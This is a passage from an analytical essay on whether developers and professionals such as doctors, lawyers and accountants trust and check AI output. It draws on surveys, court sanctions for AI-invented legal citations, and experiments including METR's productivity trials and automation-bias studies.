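Experience with agents probably builds trust for some people, but a survey taken at one time can't separate this from other explanations. People who trusted agents from the start may have used them more. Some developers may do work that agents are good at, which would raise both their trust and their use. Distrustful users may also have given up. If 100 developers use an agent, 50 of them distrust it, and 20 of those 50 stop using it, the share of users who trust it rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody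 has changed their mind.

In the Berlin survey, 27 people had tried a coding agent only once or twice. Some may never have had much use for one, and others may have given up after a bad experience. If so, they would score low on both indexes and strengthen the correlation. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same developers for a year or more and record who stops, who continues and what each believed beforehand.

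If distrustful users leave, vendors lose money when their tools are unreliable, even though surveys of the remaining users become more positive. If users stay and grow to trust the same flawed tool, vendors face less pressure to fix it. Trust may also have risen because the tools improved. Ververs and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, made coding agents reliable enough to speed their mainstream adoption.

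Stack Overflow's yearly results can't settle this either, because the mix of respondents changes each year. The rise in use shows that distrust hasn't driven developers away from AI tools as a whole, but not whether they switched products or would have used AI as much without pressure from employers.

### Who answers, and who runs the surveys

Stack Overflow's survey respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. This bias may have grown as AI changed who visits the site. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. People who are happy with their AI assistant have less reason to visit,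 so they are less likely to see the survey invitation. Responses fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to fewer than 31,000 in 2026, and those who stopped responding may have had different views from those who continued.

The bias could also run the other way, because someone who refuses to use AI may abandon a questionnaire full of questions about it. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 survey also changed its question about use and stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so even the use figures for that year aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones.

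JetBrains calls its survey "globally representative" in *AI Coding Agents* (2026). For the previous year's edition, *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), it weighted the answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. Weighting corrects for too many Python programmers or too few people from India, but it doesn't help if, among Python programmers in India, those who are keen on AI are more likely to respond. JetBrains acknowledges that some bias towards its own users may remain.

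Ververs and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. They recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups about AI and software engineering, and 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Answers from Germany and elsewhere were similar, which suggests that location mattered little, but this is little evidence of whether people in AI groups resemble other developers. The team also removed 33 people who gave the same answer to every question about dividing work between human and agent. This is a standard way to remove careless responses, but it would also remove anyone who sincerely wanted humans to do everything.

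All three companies also have a commercial interest in developers using AI heavily and worrying about checking it. Stack Overflow's 2025 blog post describes an emerging role for the site as a "human-verified source of truth for AI-generated code". McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, an interview with Stack Overflow's chief executive, says around 20,000 companies use Stack Overflow's product for managing internal knowledge. JetBrains was preparing to show a system for supervising coding agents at a trade event when it told Gulf News that nine in ten professional developers used such agents weekly (*90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*, 2026). Sonar's post says developers face a "verification bottleneck", the problem its products address.

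Commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions a company asks and which percentages it puts in the headline than to make it invent results. Stack Overflow publishes its tables, so anyone can see that the 87% includes people who trust only what they can easily check. The Berlin study, by university researchers, found a similar mixture of heavy use and unease, so the general pattern doesn't depend on companies with something to sell.

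### What people can report about themselves

Developers can say fairly reliably whether they use AI every day, but they will find it harder to say how much they rely on it. Someone who asks for a suggestion and ignores it is using AI, and so is someone who puts its code into a payment system without reading it. *Survey Questions*, from Google's software development research programme DORA, handles this better than a simple question about use. It asks how often people turned to AI when they had a problem to solve or a task to complete, from "never" to "always", and separately how much they relied on it. The answers still depend on memory and on what each person means by relying.

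Checking is even harder to measure with surveys. Programmers know they are supposed to review code, so some will claim to do it more often than they do. They may also mean different things by it. In the Berlin survey, 86% of agent users said the human should mainly or entirely make the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. Only 36% gave the human the main role in reviewing a change for gaps and risks, while another 36% gave it to the agent. A developer could therefore report that a person approves every change when the agent has done most of the reviewing. One respondent said reading the agent's code soon became boring and led to a situation where "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works."

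Nearly everyone in that survey, both users and non-users, agreed that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. This attitude is responsible, but it could weaken market pressure on vendors, because developers who blame themselves for missing a bug may not complain to the vendor whose agent wrote it.

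## Doctors, lawyers, accountants and other professionals

A doctor who acts on a wrong AI summary may harm a patient, and a lawyer who cites a case that AI invented may lose the client's lawsuit. Developers, by contrast, can often undo an AI tool's mistake before it affects anyone else. Courts and professional bodies also hold doctors and lawyers responsible for their work. If the model of how users choose is right, we would expect these professionals to check AI output more carefully than other workers do, or to use AI less.

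### Use and checking across the workforce

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The team works at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study. Among employees, 58% used AI at work at least every few months, which the study counts as regular use, and almost a third used it every week.

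About 53% were willing to trust AI for work, meaning they would rely on its output or give it the information it needed. This is closer to an intention than to trust as Lee and See define it, which is an attitude, and it is weak evidence of whether people believe the output is accurate. People were also more sceptical about AI's safety, security and ethics than about its ability to give useful answers. Someone can therefore be "wary" of AI, as 54% of all respondents were, and still expect it to handle a spreadsheet well. Gillespie and colleagues think this helps explain why people use AI despite their doubts.

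Employees who trusted AI more tended to use it more often (a correlation of 0.46). But in the 17 countries with figures for both 2022 and 2024, employees' use of AI rose while their average trust score fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The share who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56% in Brazil and from 43% to 27% in Japan. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people lowered their expectations after running into hallucinations and other errors. That is plausible, but OpenAI only released ChatGPT in late 2022, so many of the earlier respondents probably had a different kind of AI in mind.

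Among surveyed employees who used AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. Both figures include people who said this happened rarely, but 42% relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes. Although the survey was anonymous, people may have under-reported habits that make them look careless.

Employees in health care and social assistance were among the least likely to use AI at work or trust it. But once the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, they found no differences between industries in careless or inappropriate use. This is weak evidence against the prediction that people in high-stakes fields check AI's work more, because the health care category includes receptionists as well as surgeons, and the measure of careless use also includes breaking company rules and hiding the use of AI.

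Training isn't clearly a safeguard either. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to evaluate AI output regularly (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). Training may make people confident enough to skip checks, or better at recognising their own lapses.

### Doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors in the United States, has tracked their use of AI since 2023. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and early February. According to the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

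The survey report describes the same 81% as physicians "reporting any awareness or use". That figure consists of 72% who had at least one use for AI in their practice and 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The better comparison is 38% to 72%, still a large rise in three years.

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
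| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

*Share of physicians who used AI for each task, from the AMA survey.*

Physicians' attitudes were mixed but mostly favourable. Of those surveyed, 76% said AI gave at least some advantage in caring for patients, while 40% were as concerned about it as they were excited. Neither question measures whether they believe the output. The closest question asked what would help them adopt AI, and 88% said it was important that a trusted organisation validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it. If the same people answered this question and the one about AI use, at least 60% of physicians already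 used AI and also considered such validation important, though some of their tools may have had it.

The survey counts uses, not errors, so it can't show how often these tools are wrong or how often doctors notice. Some errors would be hard to notice. If a summary of a patient's chart leaves out an allergy, the doctor can find the omission only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Controlled trials, unlike surveys, can measure how often doctors accept wrong advice.

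Many doctors are also unsure who would pay for a mistake. The AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory changes by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability ranked highest on average, and 31% of doctors put them first. Doctors also wanted their standard malpractice insurance to cover AI tools. They seem to worry that they will have to pay, but most of them use AI anyway.

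### Accountants

Accounting software can flag uncertain entries, so that an accountant can check those closely and quickly approve the rest. In a field study of accountants using AI, Choi and Xie found that seniority affected how well people used these warnings. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain, and they gained less from using the system.

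CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports that 62% of accountants were concerned about errors and inaccuracy. The concern seems reasonable, since the study gives early evidence that AI errors can get past a human reviewer. But the junior accountants' problem may have been a lack of skill rather than too much trust. Someone who can't tell whether an entry is right gains little from a warning that it may be wrong. The researchers also noted that less experienced accountants sometimes underused the AI's suggestions, which doesn't suggest blind trust.

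If professionals need skill to check AI's work, AI could gradually make those checks less effective. Senior accountants learned the job by doing it themselves, and one question in MIT Sloan's article on the study is how firms should prepare for a generation that has never worked without AI. In the AMA survey, 70% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% had the same level of concern about their own skills.

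### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Researchers have measured errors more directly in law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, companies that had told lawyers their tools avoided hallucinations. The products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from relevant documents found in a database. The team registered its 202 questions in advance, so that it could not pick ones the tools had failed, and graded the answers by hand. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

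Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on just over one in six. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, answered about 42% accurately and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated at about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Roughly 45% of its complete answers were hallucinations.

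A lawyer could still save time with these tools. In the earlier example, where checking took 15 minutes and the full task took 60, a tool had to be right more than about 42% of the time to be worth using. On those timings, Lexis+ AI would save time and the Westlaw product would roughly break even. But 15 minutes may not be enough to check a legal answer. The Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. A lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed the error.

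The test covered products from the spring of 2024, and the researchers designed some questions to probe known weaknesses. Its percentages therefore don't measure how often lawyers now get false answers to everyday questions.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give newer figures for ordinary chatbots in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, the latest from late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. They counted a citation as invented only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference, so the true share of bad citations was probably higher. Later models may do better, but the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is a reason not to assume so.

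Even a low error rate matters when a document has many citations. If errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 17% chance of containing at least one invented case at the GPT-4o rate, and 64% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to look up.

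Another AI system can do some of the checking. A checking system built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted in legal briefs. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55%. This implies that about six in ten of its warnings were mistaken, so a person would still have to go through them.

### What a count of court cases can show

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve fake citations. MPR News (2025) reported in July 2025 that the database contained 206 cases. It had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Soon afterwards, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, reported 2,203 cases in a public tracker, 1,264 of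 them from 2026.

People who represent themselves account for most of the American cases. Vaquill counted 885 entries for them in the database and 587 for lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 460, more than twice the 2025 total.

These numbers can't give an error rate, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and how often a court notices invented material and writes about it. If American lawyers had used AI for 200,000 filings in 2026 and courts had caught every fake, the 361 cases would amount to an error rate of 0.18%. If lawyers had used AI for only 20,000 filings and courts had caught one fake in ten, the rate would be 18%, and nobody knows which of these guesses is closer.

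The growth in cases doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. If they used AI for three times as many filings in 2026 as in 2025, the share of those filings with a recorded fake fell. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, and more people now know to report decisions to Charlotin. On the other hand, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that we see only the cases in which somebody got caught and the court reported it.

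The database shows that many lawyers have submitted AI output without checking it properly, and that this continued after years of widely reported penalties. Each entry for fake citations records an error that no one caught before filing, so an opponent or judge had to find it.

### Who pays for an invented citation

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. They had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT invented, and when the court asked for copies, they submitted more ChatGPT output. It was the first high-profile case of this kind, and most penalties since then have been modest. By Vaquill's count, about one in five entries for American lawyers records a professional sanction, and 27% record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Some of these sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

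A lawyer who faces a $3,000 penalty for errors in a brief may still find it cheaper not to check. If checking takes two hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 each, it costs $600, so skipping it saves money on average when the chance of a penalty is below 20%. A careful lawyer would also consider the possible damage to their reputation, but a tired one might not.

Some lawyers have faced far more serious consequences. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* reports that a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 after filing a brief with fabricated quotations. In another case, a large firm paid more than $55,000 towards an opponent's legal fees. The largest sum Vaquill found for an American lawyer was just over $110,000.

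Clients can also lose cases because their lawyers don't check AI output. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case, a lawyer kept submitting invented citations after the judge had warned him. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against the client, who therefore lost without a trial, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

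An Illinois case from December 2025 is the closest example of a professional relying on AI despite distrusting it. A court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 after she used ChatGPT to draft part of a filing. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* says she had published on the dangers of using AI without verification. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but hadn't realised it could invent case law. She knew other partners would review the filing, but the lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking the cases. Each of them could reasonably believe that someone else was checking them.

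By contrast, a Louisiana lawyer fined $1,000 by a judge in May 2026 had believed the AI's output was accurate. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Both lawyers let invented material through, even though the first had warned others about AI.

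In all of these cases the penalties fell on lawyers, their firms or their clients, and none on the companies that made the tools. This is partly because courts can most easily punish the people in front of them, and whoever signs a filing is responsible for what it says. A list of court filings also wouldn't show whether a vendor had given refunds or lost contracts. But recent rules put still more responsibility on users. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed a similar rule.

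Professionals also remain responsible for their work when they buy a specialist product. When a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel in a case before the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, the court observed that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. *Commit or Abstain?* describes an October 2026 case in which someone took legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

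Penalties on users could still put pressure on vendors, because a lawyer with more to lose should be willing to pay more for a reliable tool. But lawyers need to know which tools are reliable, and the public record is little help. In about 79% of the American lawyers' entries, the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers.

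The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialist tools are more reliable. They may be, but the missing total is a problem here too. People without a lawyer mostly can't afford specialist tools, so they would rarely appear in the database as users of them, however often those tools made errors.

The penalties also encourage people to use AI better rather than stop using it. The Louisiana judge sent the lawyer on a three-hour course in AI-assisted legal practice, and the Illinois firm told the court it would retrain its lawyers. The judge in *Flycatcher* said she didn't oppose using AI for legal research and writing. If the retraining works, clients and courts will see fewer fake cases, but the vendors will keep their customers and still have reason to sell the same product.

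Much of the remaining checking falls on people who never chose the tool. Liu and colleagues note that when filers don't check their citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. An award of legal fees may compensate the opposing side, but nobody compensates the court for its time.

### Whether professionals keep AI to low-stakes work

Professionals may mostly use AI for paperwork and keep the important decisions for themselves, in which case none of this is very worrying. The AMA survey partly supports this. More than twice as many doctors used AI to summarise research as used it to help with diagnosis. Developers were also much less likely to use AI on live systems than to write code in areas they knew well.

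Work that looks like paperwork can have serious consequences. Discharge instructions tell patients which medicines to take at home, and 30% of physicians used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. A summary of the standards of care may determine which treatment a doctor chooses. If we classify these tasks as low-stakes because a professional reviews the output, we are assuming that the review catches mistakes.

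Law is a harder case for the reply. The lawyers in both *Mata* and *Flycatcher* used AI in arguments over whether a court should dismiss the case, so their clients had a great deal at stake. Vaquill found that the most common types of case among the American lawyers' entries were contract disputes, injury claims, civil rights and employment. We can't tell what fraction of lawyers' AI use these entries represent, because a harmless internal memo would never appear in the database. Most lawyers may confine AI to such memos, but hundreds have used it in work they then had to explain to a judge.

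Professionals may instead confine AI to work that feels low-stakes. In the Illinois case, the lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cases the firm cited was false. The other side then found fourteen places where the cited decisions didn't support what the brief said. Drafting one paragraph of a long brief may feel routine to a partner with eleven years' experience, especially when colleagues will read it, but an invented case there can harm the client as much as one anywhere else.

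A task's name is therefore a poor guide to its stakes. A better survey would ask professionals what would have happened if the last AI output they used had been wrong, and whether anyone had checked it against the original source. If the answers showed that people nearly always checked when a mistake could hurt someone, the reply would be much stronger.

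## Experiments on trust, reliance and checking

Experiments can test what people say about themselves in surveys. In one trial, programmers who rejected most of what an AI tool wrote still believed it had saved them time, though it had slowed them down. In other trials, doctors and members of the public followed wrong advice that they were free to ignore.

### METR's first trial

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial of AI programming tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each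 would take with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

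Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI allowed, and a typical developer would have guessed that AI had saved about 30 minutes.

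The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). But even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings gave almost the same result.

These developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all of them said they had to modify it. Their checking may well have kept bad code out of their projects, but they couldn't learn from it whether the tool was worth using. For that, they would have needed to know how long each task would have taken without AI, and they did each task only once.

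Customers who don't realise that a product is slowing them down have no reason to complain about it, which weakens the market pressure to fix it. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they misjudged the time saved. Perhaps AI makes the work less tiring, as some developers said, though another noticed no difference in effort.

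We can't conclude from the trial that AI slows down programmers in general. These developers knew their code unusually well, and there was some evidence that AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. Becker and colleagues think AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

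| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*METR's estimates from both trials.*

Neither of the new results rules out a small slowdown on its own. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, partly because of what participants said in interviews, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

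The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI.

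Holding back tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest, so it would cut the total time by 25%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. Losing the developers who benefit most from AI has a similar effect, which is why METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up.

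That reasoning depends on developers knowing roughly where AI helps them. In the first trial they were wrong about whether it helped on average, so their enthusiasm for AI on the missing tasks doesn't prove that it saves much time on them.

The refusals show that some developers had become dependent on AI, at least in the sense that they found it hard to go without. METR was offering them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. It had cut the rate from $150, though, and acknowledges that the cut probably put people off too. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

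People can depend on a tool because it saves them time or because they are out of practice at working without it. These explanations are hard to separate in a trial like this, because a developer whose skills have faded will be slower on the tasks without AI, which makes the AI look more helpful. The refusals also don't show that developers trusted the output.

Given the refusals, few of these customers are likely to give up AI altogether because of its errors. They could still switch products, since METR's rule applied to all generative AI tools rather than a particular brand.

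METR is now considering other designs. It could give every developer the same fixed tasks, so that nobody could hold any back, or have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would probably drive away even more of the developers who refuse to work without AI.

### People who receive wrong advice

A trial that measures time can't easily show how many errors people miss, so other researchers have planted errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors saw recommendations without errors. For the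 other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group's recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

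Every doctor in the trial had training, so we can't tell whether training reduced the damage, only that it didn't prevent it. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. A different simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice greatly improved their chances of a right decision.

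Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 46% of the time, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. When it was correct, every group scored about 80%.

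*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the most widely discussed chatbot experiment of 2026 and calls the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". The experiment gave members of the public problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In a well-known example, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

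In an experiment with 359 people, participants could consult a chatbot that researchers had set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people with AI were also 11.7% more confident than those without.

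| Participants | Without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 people solving puzzles | About 46% | About 71% | About 31% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Not reported | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Not reported | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Not reported | 82% | 46% |

*Share of answers that were correct. The first two puzzle figures are calculated from reported differences.*

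Many of the people counted in the 79.8% figure would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so it doesn't show that the chatbot misled people four times out of five. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, access to the chatbot improved accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and reduced it by 15 when they were wrong, compared with people who had no AI. On those figures, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would have improved people's scores overall, so following it was less foolish than "surrender" suggests. The worrying result is that people often couldn't tell the good answers from the bad, but still felt more confident.

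### Whether distrust protects people

Distrust seems to help people a little in resisting an AI's mistakes. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people with more general trust in technology were more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking hard, and people who are good at solving unfamiliar problems, rejected more of those answers.

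But low trust can't have protected people very well. If the more trusting half of participants and the less trusting half consulted the chatbot equally often, the less trusting half must have followed about 60% of the wrong answers to produce the 79.8% average, even if the other half followed all of them. Distrustful people may have consulted it less often, which would lower that figure, and not asking also protects them from wrong answers. But anyone who distrusts a tool and consults it anyway still has to work out which answers to reject.

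A more specific warning may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial didn't test the two cues separately, but the traffic light at least showed doctors which cases to check most carefully. It might work less well outside the trial, where errors aren't planted, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

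Paying people for correct answers also helps, but only to a limited extent. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment with an AI model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. A financial reward raised the score for those using AI to 16%, still below the score without AI. The increase fits the model of how people decide whether to check, which predicts that someone with more to lose will check more.

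### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have also described the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. If customers usually behaved this way, vendors would lose business after every visible error, and market pressure on them would be strong, perhaps excessively so.

One likely reason for the difference is that people have to notice a mistake before they can react to it. Someone who sees a forecast and then learns the actual result can tell how far off the forecast was. The doctors and puzzle-solvers had no reliable signal that an answer was wrong, and in the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions even gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

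But people can notice a tool's errors and still keep using it. The developers in METR's study saw bad suggestions constantly, and most kept using Cursor. They could delete a bad suggestion, keep a good one and write the rest themselves, so they never had to choose between their own judgement and the tool's for a whole piece of work. Aversion seems more likely when people have to make that choice all at once, and when they learn of a mistake only after it has done damage.

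Doctors can follow AI too readily, but they can also make too little use of a good tool. In a randomized trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. The doctors may not have known how to use the model well, so they weren't necessarily averse to it.

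### How programmers' trust changes with use

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They first attended an 80-minute class with demonstrations and a short exercise, then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

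| Change in trust | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

*Students' own reports of how their trust had changed since the previous stage.*

Of the students whose trust rose after the class, 40% reported a fall after the project. With longer use, trust rose for some students and fell for others because they had different experiences. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. The students who lost trust reacted somewhat as algorithm aversion would predict, but they had to use Copilot for the assignment, so the study can't show whether any of them would have stopped using it.

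The students also rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.15 over the study, and none of the changes in it were statistically significant. Agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next rose much more, from 2.59 to 3.83. Even at the end, they tended to disagree with the statement that they believed Copilot's output when they weren't certain it was correct.

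Taylor and Spence describe a similar attitude, in which people learn from experience what to expect from a tool but don't come to trust it much more. The instructor had deliberately shown Copilot making mistakes, and among the students whose trust rose after the class, about a quarter mentioned its incorrect code. An error may reduce trust less when it helps people predict later errors. But the study had no comparison group, and the students may have picked up their instructor's opinion of Copilot.

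People don't always act on risks they know about. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them do programming tasks with an AI assistant. None of those who did the tasks included security requirements in their first instructions to the assistant, even if they had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. They also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code.

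How long the engineers had worked before adopting AI didn't reliably predict how well they handled security. Some had devised their own precautions, such as restricting what an agent could do or asking it afterwards whether any security problems remained. Bappy and colleagues argue that AI moves security work from writing to reviewing, where it competes with deadlines. The study included 15 people and no group working without AI, so it can describe this pattern but can't show how common it is or how many extra flaws it causes.

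*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared programmers working with and without AI on short tasks. Those with AI put more of their effort into evaluating and verifying results. The researchers recruited most of the 76 participants from university classes and assigned those who rarely or never used AI for programming to the group without it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In interviews, some participants said they felt guilty about relying on AI or doubted their own ability.

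### What short experiments leave out

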